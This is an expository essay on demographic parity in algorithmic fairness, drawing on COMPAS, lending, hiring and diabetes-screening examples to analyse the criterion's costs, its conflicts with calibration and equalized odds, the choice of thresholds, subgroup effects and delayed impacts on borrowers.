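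Sale prices may also be biased. Smith and colleagues cite research that found homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were valued up to 23% lower than comparable homes elsewhere. They argue that assessments closer to sale prices would still be fairer to these owners, who pay too much tax even relative to those depressed prices.

### Criminal justice and mortgages

Demographic parity itself had a large measured cost in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They used COMPAS data to train a range of models with different degrees of parity, and a second range with different degrees of equalized odds. They then compared predictions with records of who reoffended within two years, which in practice means who was arrested again. Their counts give the following shares of correct predictions:

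| Criterion and group | Most accurate model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, Black defendants | 72.6% | 59.4% |
| Demographic parity, others | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Equalized odds, Black defendants | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| Equalized odds, others | 78.5% | 77.5% |

The adjustment for equalized odds reduced accuracy very little, although on these records it narrowed the differences in error rates without removing them. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choice of criterion, even within one data set.

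Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the loss of accuracy under demographic parity is not a real loss, because arrests are a biased measure of crime. They cite figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but only about 12.5% of illegal drug users. This is good evidence that arrest records exaggerate the difference between groups for drug offenses. But the researchers have no measure of actual offending, so they cannot test whether parity made predictions of it more accurate. Whether it did depends on how much of the gap in arrests reflects a real difference in offending, which may vary between drug offenses and violent crime.

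The model they chose to represent parity also weakens the argument. It gave about 98% of both groups the same prediction, apparently low risk. It was hardly more accurate than calling everyone low risk, which would have been right for 58% of Black defendants and 71% of others. The model satisfied parity mainly by treating nearly everyone alike, which loses information about individuals even if the groups offend at the same rate. Setting the cut-off at the same rank within each group would also satisfy parity but would still separate people by risk. Much of the measured loss may therefore come from the method rather than from parity or biased arrests.

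The paper also describes an earlier study of US mortgage applications from 2019, in which an adjustment reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. The adjusted model approved 12,494 of them instead of 4,722, and its false positive rate more than quadrupled.

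Accuracy here means agreement with lenders' past decisions, so a false positive is someone the model approves but a lender turned down, whether or not that person would have repaid. If lenders rejected many creditworthy Black applicants, the adjusted model may have been right about many of these cases. If the applicants would have defaulted, approval could have harmed both them and the lender. It is impossible to tell from the approval data which is true, and repayment records would not fully settle this, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

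### Why theory and field results can both be right

If the best unconstrained predictor, η, has different score distributions in different groups, parity always reduces accuracy on the outcomes that define η. A field study can still find no loss, or even a gain, because its starting model is not η, its criterion is not parity, few decisions change, or it measures accuracy against better outcome data than the data used in training.

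A poor starting model can hide the accuracy lost by imposing parity. Suppose true performance averages 50 in A and 46 in B, but a model trained on very few people from B predicts an average of 40 for them. Of the 10-point gap it predicts, 6 points are false, so by the formula for false gaps, the projection reduces the error. With B at 30% of applicants, the error falls from 10.8 to 6.6, even though the groups really differ. Correcting the model would reduce the error to 0, and imposing parity would then raise it to 3.36. A study that compared parity only with the original model would show a gain in accuracy and miss this loss.

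The loss of accuracy from enforcing parity may also return as models improve. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, a learned score violates demographic parity and equalized odds more strongly as its risk approaches the lowest possible value. By contrast, accurate learning without any constraint tends to produce calibration within groups.

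When a program has limited capacity, the loss from imposing parity can be too small to notice. Suppose a program has 100 places and two equally large groups, and would normally choose 60 people from A and 40 from B. To equalize the selection rates, it replaces ten people from A with ten from B. If those from A each have a 70% chance of needing help and those from B a 66% chance, the program reaches only 0.4 fewer people in need on average. This loss is real, but a field study would be very unlikely to detect it. If those from B each had only a 30% chance, the program would reach four fewer on average. At a fixed capacity, the loss therefore depends on the people near the cut-off, and even a large gap between the groups' averages isn't enough to determine it.

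Better models and more data eventually remove the errors of a poor starting model, but not bias in the outcome records. If those records are biased ratings, a model that fits them more closely also reproduces the false gap between groups more exactly, and it will score better on any test that uses the same ratings.

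## What demographic parity ignores about outcomes

Demographic parity makes no use of outcome records, even when they are accurate. It compares predictions with group membership, so anyone can check it without knowing whether any prediction came true, which is convenient when outcomes are unknown. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for organizations that use profiles to pick people for closer investigation. Under this framework, a group that makes up a quarter of the population should also make up a quarter of the people picked, which is demographic parity. The check gives the same result whether or not the organization picked the right people.

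### A predictor that is always right

Suppose a bank knows for certain who would repay a loan. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 in A and 700 in B would repay. The bank lends to exactly those people, so it makes no mistakes. It approves 90% of A and 70% of B, which violates parity. The ratio of the two rates, 0.78, also falls below the four-fifths threshold.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use this kind of case to object to demographic parity. They write that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it only represents what actually happens. To satisfy parity, the bank would have to deliberately make at least 200 mistakes, by turning down people in A who would repay, lending to people in B who would default, or both.

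The perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues intended, because everyone with the same outcome gets the same prediction. It is also calibrated within groups. When base rates differ, equalized odds and calibration generally conflict for imperfect predictors, but demographic parity conflicts with accuracy however good the predictions become. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that a group's average true risk equals its base rate, whichever features are used to calculate the risk. Better information about applicants spreads out the scores within each group, but the averages stay 20 points apart.

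### Whether the outcome is the right target

Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, defend parity by separating prediction from decision. A lender can use statistics to predict who will repay, but deciding who gets a loan also distributes something valuable, and a fair distribution may not follow even perfectly predicted outcomes. The recorded outcome is also often just a convenient stand-in for what matters. A college might predict applicants' grades, for example, but Foulds and Pan cite evidence that poverty and racism lower grades, so they doubt that an accurate prediction of them is a fair basis for admission.

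The bank may have a similar problem. Suppose 200 of the 300 people in B who would default would do so only because lenders charge B higher interest. The bank's predictions are still correct, but they describe repayment on unfair terms. On ordinary terms, 900 people in each group would repay, and a perfect predictor of that outcome would satisfy parity. Equal approval rates would help these 200 people only if the bank also lowered their interest rate, because they would default at the higher one.

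This reply works only when there is a specific reason to reject the recorded outcome as the target. If B repays less often because its members are younger and earn less, the bank is predicting the right outcome and the objection stands. Someone could still want both groups to get equal shares of the loans, but would need a moral argument for that.

Equalized odds depends even more on the target. If supervisors underrate everyone in group B, a model that exactly reproduces their ratings satisfies equalized odds with respect to those ratings. Demographic parity at least does not measure fairness against the ratings.

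### Why parity rules out calibration

When base rates differ, no score can satisfy parity and be calibrated within groups. Suppose a score g is calibrated. In each group, people with a given score then have an average outcome equal to that score, and averaging over all the scores in the group gives

E[g | S = s] = E[Y | S = s]

The average score in each group therefore equals the group's average outcome. Under parity, the average scores must be equal, so the average outcomes must be equal too. This applies to salaries as well as yes-or-no outcomes.

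A weaker form of calibration doesn't help. It requires only that each score correspond to the same average outcome in both groups, and that average need not equal the score, as with a risk scale from 1 to 10. Under this condition, if both groups have the same distribution of scores, their overall average outcomes must still match.

Equal base rates make it possible to have both parity and calibration, but don't guarantee it. In an earlier example, both groups performed equally well on average, but CVs predicted performance better in A than in B. The projection there still gives the same score to people with different expected performance. The firm could keep both properties by discarding some of what it knows about A, for instance by giving everyone the average score.

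### Why parity usually rules out equalized odds

For a yes-or-no outcome and a yes-or-no decision, let b_s be the base rate in group s. Under equalized odds, the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f are the same in both groups, so the share of group s that the classifier selects is

b_s t + (1 − b_s) f = f + b_s (t − f)

Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

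(b_A − b_B)(t − f)

Suppose a classifier selects a fraction t of the people who would repay a loan and a fraction f of those who would default, and that t and f are the same in both groups. The gap in selection rates between the groups is then (t − f) times the gap in their base rates of repayment. Demographic parity requires the gap in selection rates to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, the classifier's decisions carry no information about who will repay, and Bargh and colleagues describe it as a random classifier. If t is 0.7 and f is 0.3, the gap in selection rates is 40% of the gap in base rates.

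The same result holds for scores, because a score satisfies equalized odds only if it does so at every cut-off. The result does not fully carry over to outcomes with more than two values. Suppose 20% of the workers in A are poor, 30% average and 50% good, while in B 40% are poor, 30% average and 30% good. A firm that hires 80% of average workers and 20% of both poor and good ones satisfies parity and equalized odds, and its decisions carry some information about ability. But no employer would want this rule. If one group has a larger share of good workers and a smaller share of poor ones, a rule that hires more often at every higher level of ability cannot meet both criteria.

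### Partial combinations

A firm can still combine parity with one of the two conditions of equalized odds. Bargh and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. It has 6,000 applications from experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom do. Each cell below gives the figure for experienced workers, then the figure for young workers. The last column is calculated from Bargh and colleagues' counts.

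| What the groups have in common | Selected | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selected people who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate and both error rates | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 33%, 10% |
| Both error rates | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 54%, 21% |
| Selection rate and true positive rate | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 78%, 23% |
| Selection rate and false positive rate | 35%, 35% | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 23% |

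The first row is the random classifier. In the third row, both groups have the same selection rate, and people who would repay have the same chance of selection in both groups. The bank achieves this by selecting many more young workers who would not repay. In the fourth row, the groups have the same false positive rate, but an experienced worker who would repay is much less likely to be selected than a young one who would repay.

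Improving the classifier can make the remaining difference worse. With parity at a selection rate q and a common true positive rate t, the false positive rate in B exceeds that in A by

(b_A − b_B)(t − q) / ((1 − b_A)(1 − b_B))

In the third row, this is about 16 percentage points. If the bank found 90% of the people who would repay in each group and still selected 30% of each group, the false positive rates would be 0% and 23%. Whether the difference matters depends on what people are selected for. A false positive mostly wastes the reviewer's time if they are selected for a closer review, but leads to a default if they are selected for the loan itself.

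An audit that measures only selection rates cannot distinguish these cases. The third and fourth rows satisfy parity although their error rates differ, while the second row violates it although error rates are equal. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend checking base rates before drawing conclusions from a parity check. If outcomes are unknown, the auditor can at least try to estimate whether base rates are likely to differ.

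### What a projected score means

Because projected scores are not calibrated, the same score can correspond to a different expected outcome in each group. In the example with normally distributed scores, a projected score of 56.4 corresponds to an expected outcome of 60 in A and 48 in B, a difference of 12 points. The difference grows with the score, from 8 points at 37.6 to 14 at 65.8.

A routine check could easily miss this, because the scores look perfectly calibrated when the groups are pooled. If there are no ties, someone who knows a person's group and both groups' distributions can convert 56.4 back into the original 60 or 48. But a user who lacks this information, or doesn't know about the adjustment, may read the number as a forecast.

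Medical dosing is the clearest case of harm. Suppose the scores are doses of a drug in milligrams. A patient in A who needs 60 gets 56.4, and a patient in B who needs 48 also gets 56.4, which is 17.5% too much. Nobody benefits from either error, because patients don't compete for the right dose. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that fairness criteria matter most when a decision has to settle competing claims. A defendant's claim to freedom may compete with other people's safety, but in much of medicine the patient and the doctor both want the most accurate prediction.

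Paulus and Kent class lending as a case of competing interests, because the applicant wants the money and the bank has to stay solvent. But a borrower also has an interest in an accurate forecast. Suppose a bank earns $10 on every loan that is repaid and loses $40 on every default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%. Two thirds of applicants are in group A and the rest are in group B. At one rank within the groups, the probability is 90% in A and 75% in B, and the projection gives both applicants 85%. The bank approves both, although the applicant from B has a 25% chance of default instead of the reported 15%. At a lower rank, the probabilities are 83% and 68%, and both become 78%. The bank turns down both applicants, although a loan to the one from A would be profitable on average.

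The bank may not notice the problem at the higher rank. For every two loans to A that earn $5 each on average, it makes one loan to B that loses $2.50. The total is $7.50, the same as three loans at 85% would earn. But the borrowers from B face a higher risk of default than they were led to expect. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a borrower who defaults pays fees and penalties and finds it harder to get credit later. Some people would reasonably accept a 25% risk of default, but they need to know the figure to decide.

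The loss of calibration matters much less when a score only ranks people for a scarce good. Suppose a foundation gives 100 scholarships to the applicants with the highest projected scores. Nobody uses the 56.4 as a forecast, and a rank within the group would do just as well. A student with an expected outcome of 48 is not worse off for getting a scholarship. Applicants from A who would have won one under the original scores lose out, as does the foundation if it wanted to fund the students with the best prospects. Calibration alone does not settle who should get the scholarships. But if students who fail their first year have to pay the money back, the difference between an expected outcome of 48 and one of 60 matters to the winners as well.

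An organization that wants parity in its awards can therefore rank people by the projected score and advise them using the original prediction. The National Academies committee recommended something similar for the GATB.

### The case for a single threshold

Many critics of parity would use the original predictions for the decision too. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, develop the argument for judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Let r be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining someone, as a fraction of the benefit of preventing such a crime. Detention then has an expected net benefit of

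r − c

Detaining a defendant is worthwhile when their risk r is above the threshold c, whatever their group. If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold is 25% for everyone. Parity would require a different threshold for each group, as in the earlier probation example.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) notes that the optimal threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the chance of each outcome at a given score, but not on how many people have each score. Demographic parity does depend on how many people in each group are above the threshold, so the best threshold would satisfy it only by coincidence. An expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) proves that for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision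 for each person satisfies parity. This is true even of groups with equal base rates if their risks are distributed differently.

An example from diabetes screening illustrates the argument with survey data on about 15,000 US adults. Earlier research had recommended a blood test for anyone with a diabetes risk of at least 1.5%.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 11% | 9% |
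| Share tested at a 1.5% threshold | 81% | 69% |
| Threshold under parity | 2.2% | 1% |
| Share tested under parity | 75% | 75% |

A threshold of 1.5% makes sense if early treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of a test, including the discomfort and time off work. On average, an Asian American with a 2% risk would then gain a third of the test's cost by being tested, but isn't tested under parity. A white American with a 1.2% risk would lose a fifth of the test's cost by being tested, but is tested under parity. There are enough tests for everybody, so neither loss helps anyone else. Someone who wanted to reduce the unequal burden of diabetes would have no reason to prefer parity here.

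In criminal justice the interests do compete, and the disparity is much larger. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues studied 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A single risk threshold set to detain the riskiest 30% would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. If judges instead detained an equal share of each group, 17% of those detained would be people the single threshold would release. An equal number of riskier defendants would go free, and the researchers estimate that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%.

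Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such a change can hurt both groups. If the best threshold is 25%, parity in their Broward County data requires thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 16% for white defendants. (The paper swaps the two figures, but its discussion makes clear which was meant.) White defendants with a risk of 20% would go to jail unnecessarily. And since most violence happens between people who know each other, the victims of the additional Black defendants released would mostly come from Black communities. This second point omits the benefit to those communities of getting back people whom judges would otherwise have detained, which they may value more than a threshold of 25% implies.

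Using one threshold can also be defended as equal treatment, because it holds everybody to the same standard of risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, observes that using miscalibrated scores is equivalent to using the wrong thresholds. The projection is an example, since a single cut-off of 56.4 on the projected scores is equivalent to a cut-off of 60 for A and 48 for B on the original scores.

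Holding everyone to the same risk threshold often requires a predictor that takes group membership into account. The COMPAS score ignores gender, but women with a score of 7 reoffend about 55% of the time and men with the same score about 65%, so a common cut-off is stricter for women. In the diabetes data, leaving race out of the model turns a nominal threshold of 1.5% into an actual one of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Parity requires a threshold of 2.2% for Asian patients, which is closer to the recommended 1.5%. Someone who rejects parity because it withholds useful tests from high-risk patients should therefore object to the race-blind model too.

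### Calibrated scores that leave out information

A decision maker can discriminate even with a perfectly calibrated score and a single threshold for everyone, because the score can still ignore most of what the decision maker could know.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues give an example in which 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. A dishonest official who wants to release every white defendant uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with risk scores of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, since 20% of the people with a score of 20% reoffend in both races. If everyone with a score above 30% is jailed, Black defendants with a score of 40% go to jail while white defendants with equally bad records go free.

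A bank could score loan applicants only by neighborhood. If Black and white neighbors default equally often, the score is calibrated. But if Black applicants tend to live where default rates are high, the bank will deny loans to reliable Black applicants whose incomes and credit histories would have qualified them. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole districts. They add that an inexperienced engineer could produce the same result by leaving out important predictors.

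A parity check would flag both cases because the groups' selection rates differ. This is an advantage over a calibration check, but parity would also flag the diabetes screening, where the different rates help both groups. The scores, outcomes and group records are not enough to distinguish the cases. An auditor also has to find out what information was available and whether the model used it equally well for everyone. Long therefore treats calibration as necessary for a fair procedure once the thresholds are right, but not sufficient, since the procedure may still be inaccurate without good reason.

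Calibration also depends on the recorded outcome. Suppose the police are 1.5 times as likely to arrest members of B as members of A for the same behavior. If recorded risk matches actual risk in A, a recorded risk of 25% in B corresponds to an actual risk of about 17%. Using a single threshold on recorded risk then holds B to a stricter standard, even though the scores fit the arrest records perfectly. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes, where they expect less bias than for minor drug offenses, but they acknowledge there is no easy solution.

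### When separate thresholds make sense

A single threshold is best only if errors do the same harm whoever they affect and each decision can be judged on its own. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that these conditions often fail. Detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm than detaining a white one. Lending standards that differ by group might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse student body may benefit all students. When places are limited, a college or an employer may have reasons to give priority to one group.

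Any of these reasons can justify separate thresholds, but the size of the difference should depend on the reason. If detaining a member of B does 20% more harm than detaining a member of A, the threshold for B rises from 25% to 30%. If the police later arrest more people for minor offenses, which changes the number of low-risk people in B, that threshold stays at 30%. The thresholds that parity requires would move, even though neither the harm of detention nor the danger from any particular defendant had changed.

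## What demographic parity permits inside groups and after the decision

Demographic parity restricts what share of each group gets a given prediction, but not which members get it or what the decision does to them afterwards. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified, and a firm hires 40 from each. The firm reads A's applications carefully. The table compares this way of choosing from A with two ways of choosing from B.

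| | Group A, careful choice | Group B, random choice | Group B, deliberately bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Qualified people among those hired | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| A qualified applicant's chance of being hired | 72% | 40% | 0% |

Both ways of choosing from B satisfy parity. The firm can't blame parity for the difference, because the base rates are equal and it could have chosen carefully from both groups. Equalized odds would rule out both, but an auditor can check that criterion only with records of who was qualified.

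### Choosing the wrong members of a group

Dwork and colleagues used three examples to argue that parity is not enough. In one, an organization picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will seem to justify excluding the group later. In a milder version, auditors count the minority candidates a firm interviews, and the firm invites enough of them but takes less care to find the strongest.

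If the original score is sound, the projection does not favour a group's weaker applicants, because it keeps people in order within each group and a cut-off takes the top-ranked members of both. But the projection works on any score, so a firm that reversed one group's scores beforehand would put that group's weakest applicants at the top and still satisfy parity. An auditor should therefore check that, within each group, people with higher original scores have better outcomes.

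Another example involves no bad intent. In group B the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in group A the reverse is true. Suppose ability averages 70 among finance students in A and engineers in B, and 50 among everyone else. Half of each group studies each subject, and two thirds of applicants come from A. A group-blind model then predicts about 63 for finance and 57 for engineering, so a firm that prefers higher scores hires the stronger half of A and the weaker half of B. These scores already have the same distribution in both groups, so the projection would leave them unchanged. A group-aware model avoids the mistake because it can learn what each subject indicates in each group.

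In the remaining example, an advertiser shows an ad to equal shares of two groups, but picks members of B who are likely to want the product and members of A who are not. If 100 people from each group see the ad, and 40 from B click on it but only one from A does, then 98% of those who click belong to B. The audience satisfies parity, but the advertiser can infer that anyone who clicks probably belongs to B, and could offer those people worse terms. Projecting a genuine estimate of interest would send the ad to the most interested people in each group, though the groups' response rates could still differ.

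### Weak evidence that looks strong

Even with an honest score, the projection can exaggerate differences within a group. Take a more extreme version of the earlier example in which both groups perform equally well but CVs predict performance less well in B. Both groups average 50, and the predictions now have a standard deviation of 10 in A and only 2 in B. With 70% of applicants in A, the common standard deviation after projection is

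0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

The projection therefore multiplies the difference between any two predictions in B by 3.8. Two applicants in B with predictions of 48 and 52 end up with 42.4 and 57.6, although the firm has learned nothing new about either of them.

For B, the projected scores are less accurate than ignoring the CVs and giving everyone a score of 50. The constant score would add 4 to the group's mean squared error, while the projection adds 5.6², or about 31. In general, if the projection keeps a group's average and multiplies the differences around it by k, it adds (k − 1)² times the variance of the original scores. Giving everyone the average adds only the variance, so the projection is less accurate for the group whenever k is above 2. With A at 70% of applicants, k for B is above 2 when A's scores are more than about 2.4 times as spread out as B's.

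A cut-off of 57.6 would select the top 16% of each group. Expected performance would average about 65 for those selected from A and about 53 for those from B. A manager who compared only the people hired might conclude that B is less able, although the groups perform equally well overall. The firm would have produced the self-fulfilling prophecy unintentionally. Ranking candidates within B is still of some use, since random hires from B would average 50, but a firm that also used the scores to set pay would be paying for differences it has little reason to believe in.

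The method that Dwork and colleagues propose for imposing parity handles such a group differently. An agreed measure of how different two people are for the task limits how much their chances of any outcome may differ within each group. The method randomly matches each member of one group to a counterpart in the other, with odds chosen to keep counterparts as similar as possible, and gives that person the treatment the counterpart would get. Like the projection, it uses optimal transport. But if CVs barely distinguish the applicants in B, they must all have nearly the same odds of each match, so small differences between them lead to only small differences in their chances.

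The disadvantage is that chance then decides most outcomes in B. The method also needs the agreed measure of similarity, and Dwork and colleagues say that one of the most challenging parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that such a measure is available. Better information about B would help under either method.

### Subgroups

In this invented example, a firm selects half of its applicants and satisfies parity by race and by sex, but not for the combinations of the two:

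| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 170 | 42.5% |
| White women | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Black men | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All men | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| All women | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| All white applicants | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Black women have 30 fewer places than they would if all four subgroups were selected at the same rate. Parity by race therefore requires Black men to have 30 extra places, and parity by sex requires white women to have 30 extra. White men are also 30 places short, but there are so many of them that this lowers their rate by only 7.5 points. Kearns and colleagues call such cases fairness gerrymandering. Their own example is a classifier that selects all Black men and all white women and nobody else.

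Projecting scores by race alone would not help Black women here. If their original scores are mostly below those of Black men, the projection keeps them lower. Treating the four combinations of race and gender as separate groups would solve the problem in the table.

Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that adding subgroups is not enough to ensure fairness. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion subgroups, many of them empty, so some researchers check only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics. Kong replies that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression the check should detect, so this rule can leave out the people who most need protection.

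Some groups don't appear in the data. Kong describes what happens to Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary researcher, at airport security. The operator of the body scanner has to choose "male" or "female", and either choice leads the machine to flag part of Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious. Nobody can compare false alarm rates for nonbinary travelers if the system has no category for them. For Kong, deciding which groups count is a political question that can't be answered with statistics.

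The objection is a convincing argument that parity across subgroups doesn't guarantee fairness, but a weaker argument against checking subgroups at all. Comparing four combinations of race and sex takes little data and would catch the failure in the table. A firm can also choose further subgroups based on evidence of discrimination against them rather than their size. This still requires judgment, but the firm can state its reasons and others can dispute them.

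Kong also doubts that equal rates are the right goal for severely underrepresented groups. If 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy program, admitting one third of each group satisfies demographic parity, but it adds ten men and one woman and leaves the field much as it was. Kong thinks the program may need to admit two of the women, or all three.

### Drift towards the majority

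Adding a parity requirement to training may give every group the majority group's rate of positive outcomes, rather than a rate between the groups' original rates. In *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) prove that the classifier with the fewest errors subject to parity does this if one group makes up more than half of the data and the features and group together determine the outcome.

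The earlier example, with base rates of 60% in A and 30% in B, fits this result. If A is the larger group, whether it makes up 51% of applicants or 90%, raising the common selection rate from 30% to 60% removes more errors in A than it adds in B.

If the engineer allows a small violation of parity, ε, the result holds approximately. With a majority share of 1/2 + δ, the distance between any group's predictions and the majority's outcomes is at most

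(1/2 + 1/(4δ)) ε

Here the distance is total variation, and ε is the sum of the differences between each group's rates and the overall rates. The bound is about 1.3ε for a majority of 80%. It rises to 25.5ε for a majority of 51%, where it is of little use unless parity is nearly exact.

The researchers also trained neural networks on data with the majority's share set to 80%. The table gives the share of each group with a negative prediction, which means no reoffending in the COMPAS data and a low income in the census data.

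| Data and group | Ordinary training | Training for parity | Parity with the proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white majority | 46.0% | 46.3% | 61.6% |
| COMPAS, white minority | 74.7% | 49.0% | 62.5% |
| Census, male majority | 74.0% | 75.0% | 83.4% |
| Census, female minority | 92.3% | 77.3% | 84.6% |

In both cases, almost all of the adjustment was to predictions for the minority, which can help or hurt its members. The model predicted high incomes for more women, but it also predicted reoffending for about half of the white defendants instead of a quarter. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a model classified people's gender, and people without blond hair were the minority. Training for parity raised the share of that minority labeled female from 57.3% to 98.8%, with little change in overall accuracy.

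Lei and colleagues propose training the model for the worst case over a range of possible group shares, so that it can't rely on one group being the majority. This brought the common rates close to the midpoint between the groups (last column) and reduced accuracy by less than one further percentage point.

Lei and colleagues leave post-processing to future research, but part of the answer follows from the projection formula. Projected scores lean towards the majority only in proportion to its size. In the same example, people at the middle ranks get a score equal to A's share of the population. If that share rises from 49% to 51%, their scores hardly change, but with a cut-off of 1/2, the selection rate in both groups jumps from 30% to 60%. The strong drift therefore comes from measuring error by the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions, and a firm that uses projected scores with that cut-off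 will have it too.

Majority bias can also arise without any parity requirement. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show that ordinary training can produce stereotyped predictors that neglect features specific to the minority. Such a predictor could give B badly ordered scores in a narrow range, which the projection would then stretch.

### Loans that lower credit scores

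A decision can also change the people it affects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose borrowers gain credit score points if they repay and lose points if they default. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. A borrower with repayment probability ρ therefore has an expected change of

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A borrower's score rises on average only if the probability of repayment, ρ, is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at a ρ of 80%. A bank that maximizes profit then lends only to people whose scores will rise on average.

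Under parity, the bank may go further. In the following example, each row is a fifth of each group.

| Rank within the group | Repayment probability in A | Repayment probability in B | Expected change in score from a loan in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 98% | 85% | +41.25 |
| Second | 95% | 70% | +7.50 |
| Third | 90% | 50% | −37.50 |
| Fourth | 85% | 35% | −71.25 |
| Lowest fifth | 60% | 20% | −105.00 |

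The bank now has to choose one lending rate for both groups, weighing its profits in A against its losses in B. The smaller B is, the less those losses matter and the more the bank lends.

| Policy | Share of A that gets a loan | Share of B that gets a loan | Average change in score across B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parity | 80% | 20% | +8.25 |
| Parity, B is 40% of applicants | 40% | 40% | +9.75 |
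| Parity, B is 20% of applicants | 60% | 60% | +2.25 |
| Parity, B is 8% of applicants | 80% | 80% | −12.00 |

Parity can make B better off, reduce its gains or leave it worse off than before, even when the borrowers are identical in each case. Liu and colleagues prove that all of these outcomes are possible. They also simulated lending using about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers set at 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but requiring equal true positive rates did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and neither criterion lowered the average.

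Requiring equal true positive rates can be worse for B than requiring demographic parity. Under some distributions it lowers B's average score while parity raises it, and it can make the bank lend less to B than it would without any constraint. Parity never reduces lending to B if B starts with the lower lending rate.

The harm depends on the bank's estimates being right. If the bank underestimates how often B repays, it lends too little to B at first, and parity is more likely to help. In the example, the loans to the third fifth of B would raise scores if these borrowers' true repayment probability were 70% instead of 50%. The model also assumes that refusal does no harm. Refusing a loan does almost no harm to a credit score, but a patient who is refused treatment may get worse. Liu and colleagues cite a model of the labor market by Hu and Chen, in which imposing parity on temporary jobs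 leads to an equitable long-run outcome in permanent jobs.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* uses the same lending model to show when a fairer policy also benefits the bank. Lending to people just below the break-even point costs the bank very little. If those who repay return as safer customers, and the bank counts only the results of loans it makes, it lowers its later losses by lending slightly more to group B than the profit-maximizing policy does. With the simulation's values, a borrower whose chance of repaying is just under 80% also gains about 30 credit-score points on average. This supports some movement towards equal lending rates, but full parity may go well past the point where borrowers gain.

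If the bank judges its policy by accuracy, the policy can appear to improve when borrowers default, because defaulting lowers their scores and makes them easier to classify correctly. Higher accuracy after the policy starts is therefore not evidence that borrowers are better off.

Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximizing the improvement in B's average score, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of B if the limit allowed it, whatever B's share of the population. But this approach requires a good model of how loans affect people, which parity does not need.

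### Equality by making some people worse off

Even where parity helped B in the lending example, it hurt A much more. When B made up 40% of applicants, the bank stopped lending to two fifths of A, applicants with repayment probabilities of 90% and 85%. The average gain in A fell from 45.6 points to about 26.9, while the average gain in B rose by 1.5 points.

Helping B did not require any loss to A. The bank could have kept lending to 80% of A and also lent to 40% of B. B would have been as well off as under parity, A would have lost nothing, and the bank's expected profit would have been about 50% higher than under parity. Philosophers use the term "leveling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else. A bank could even satisfy parity by lending to nobody.

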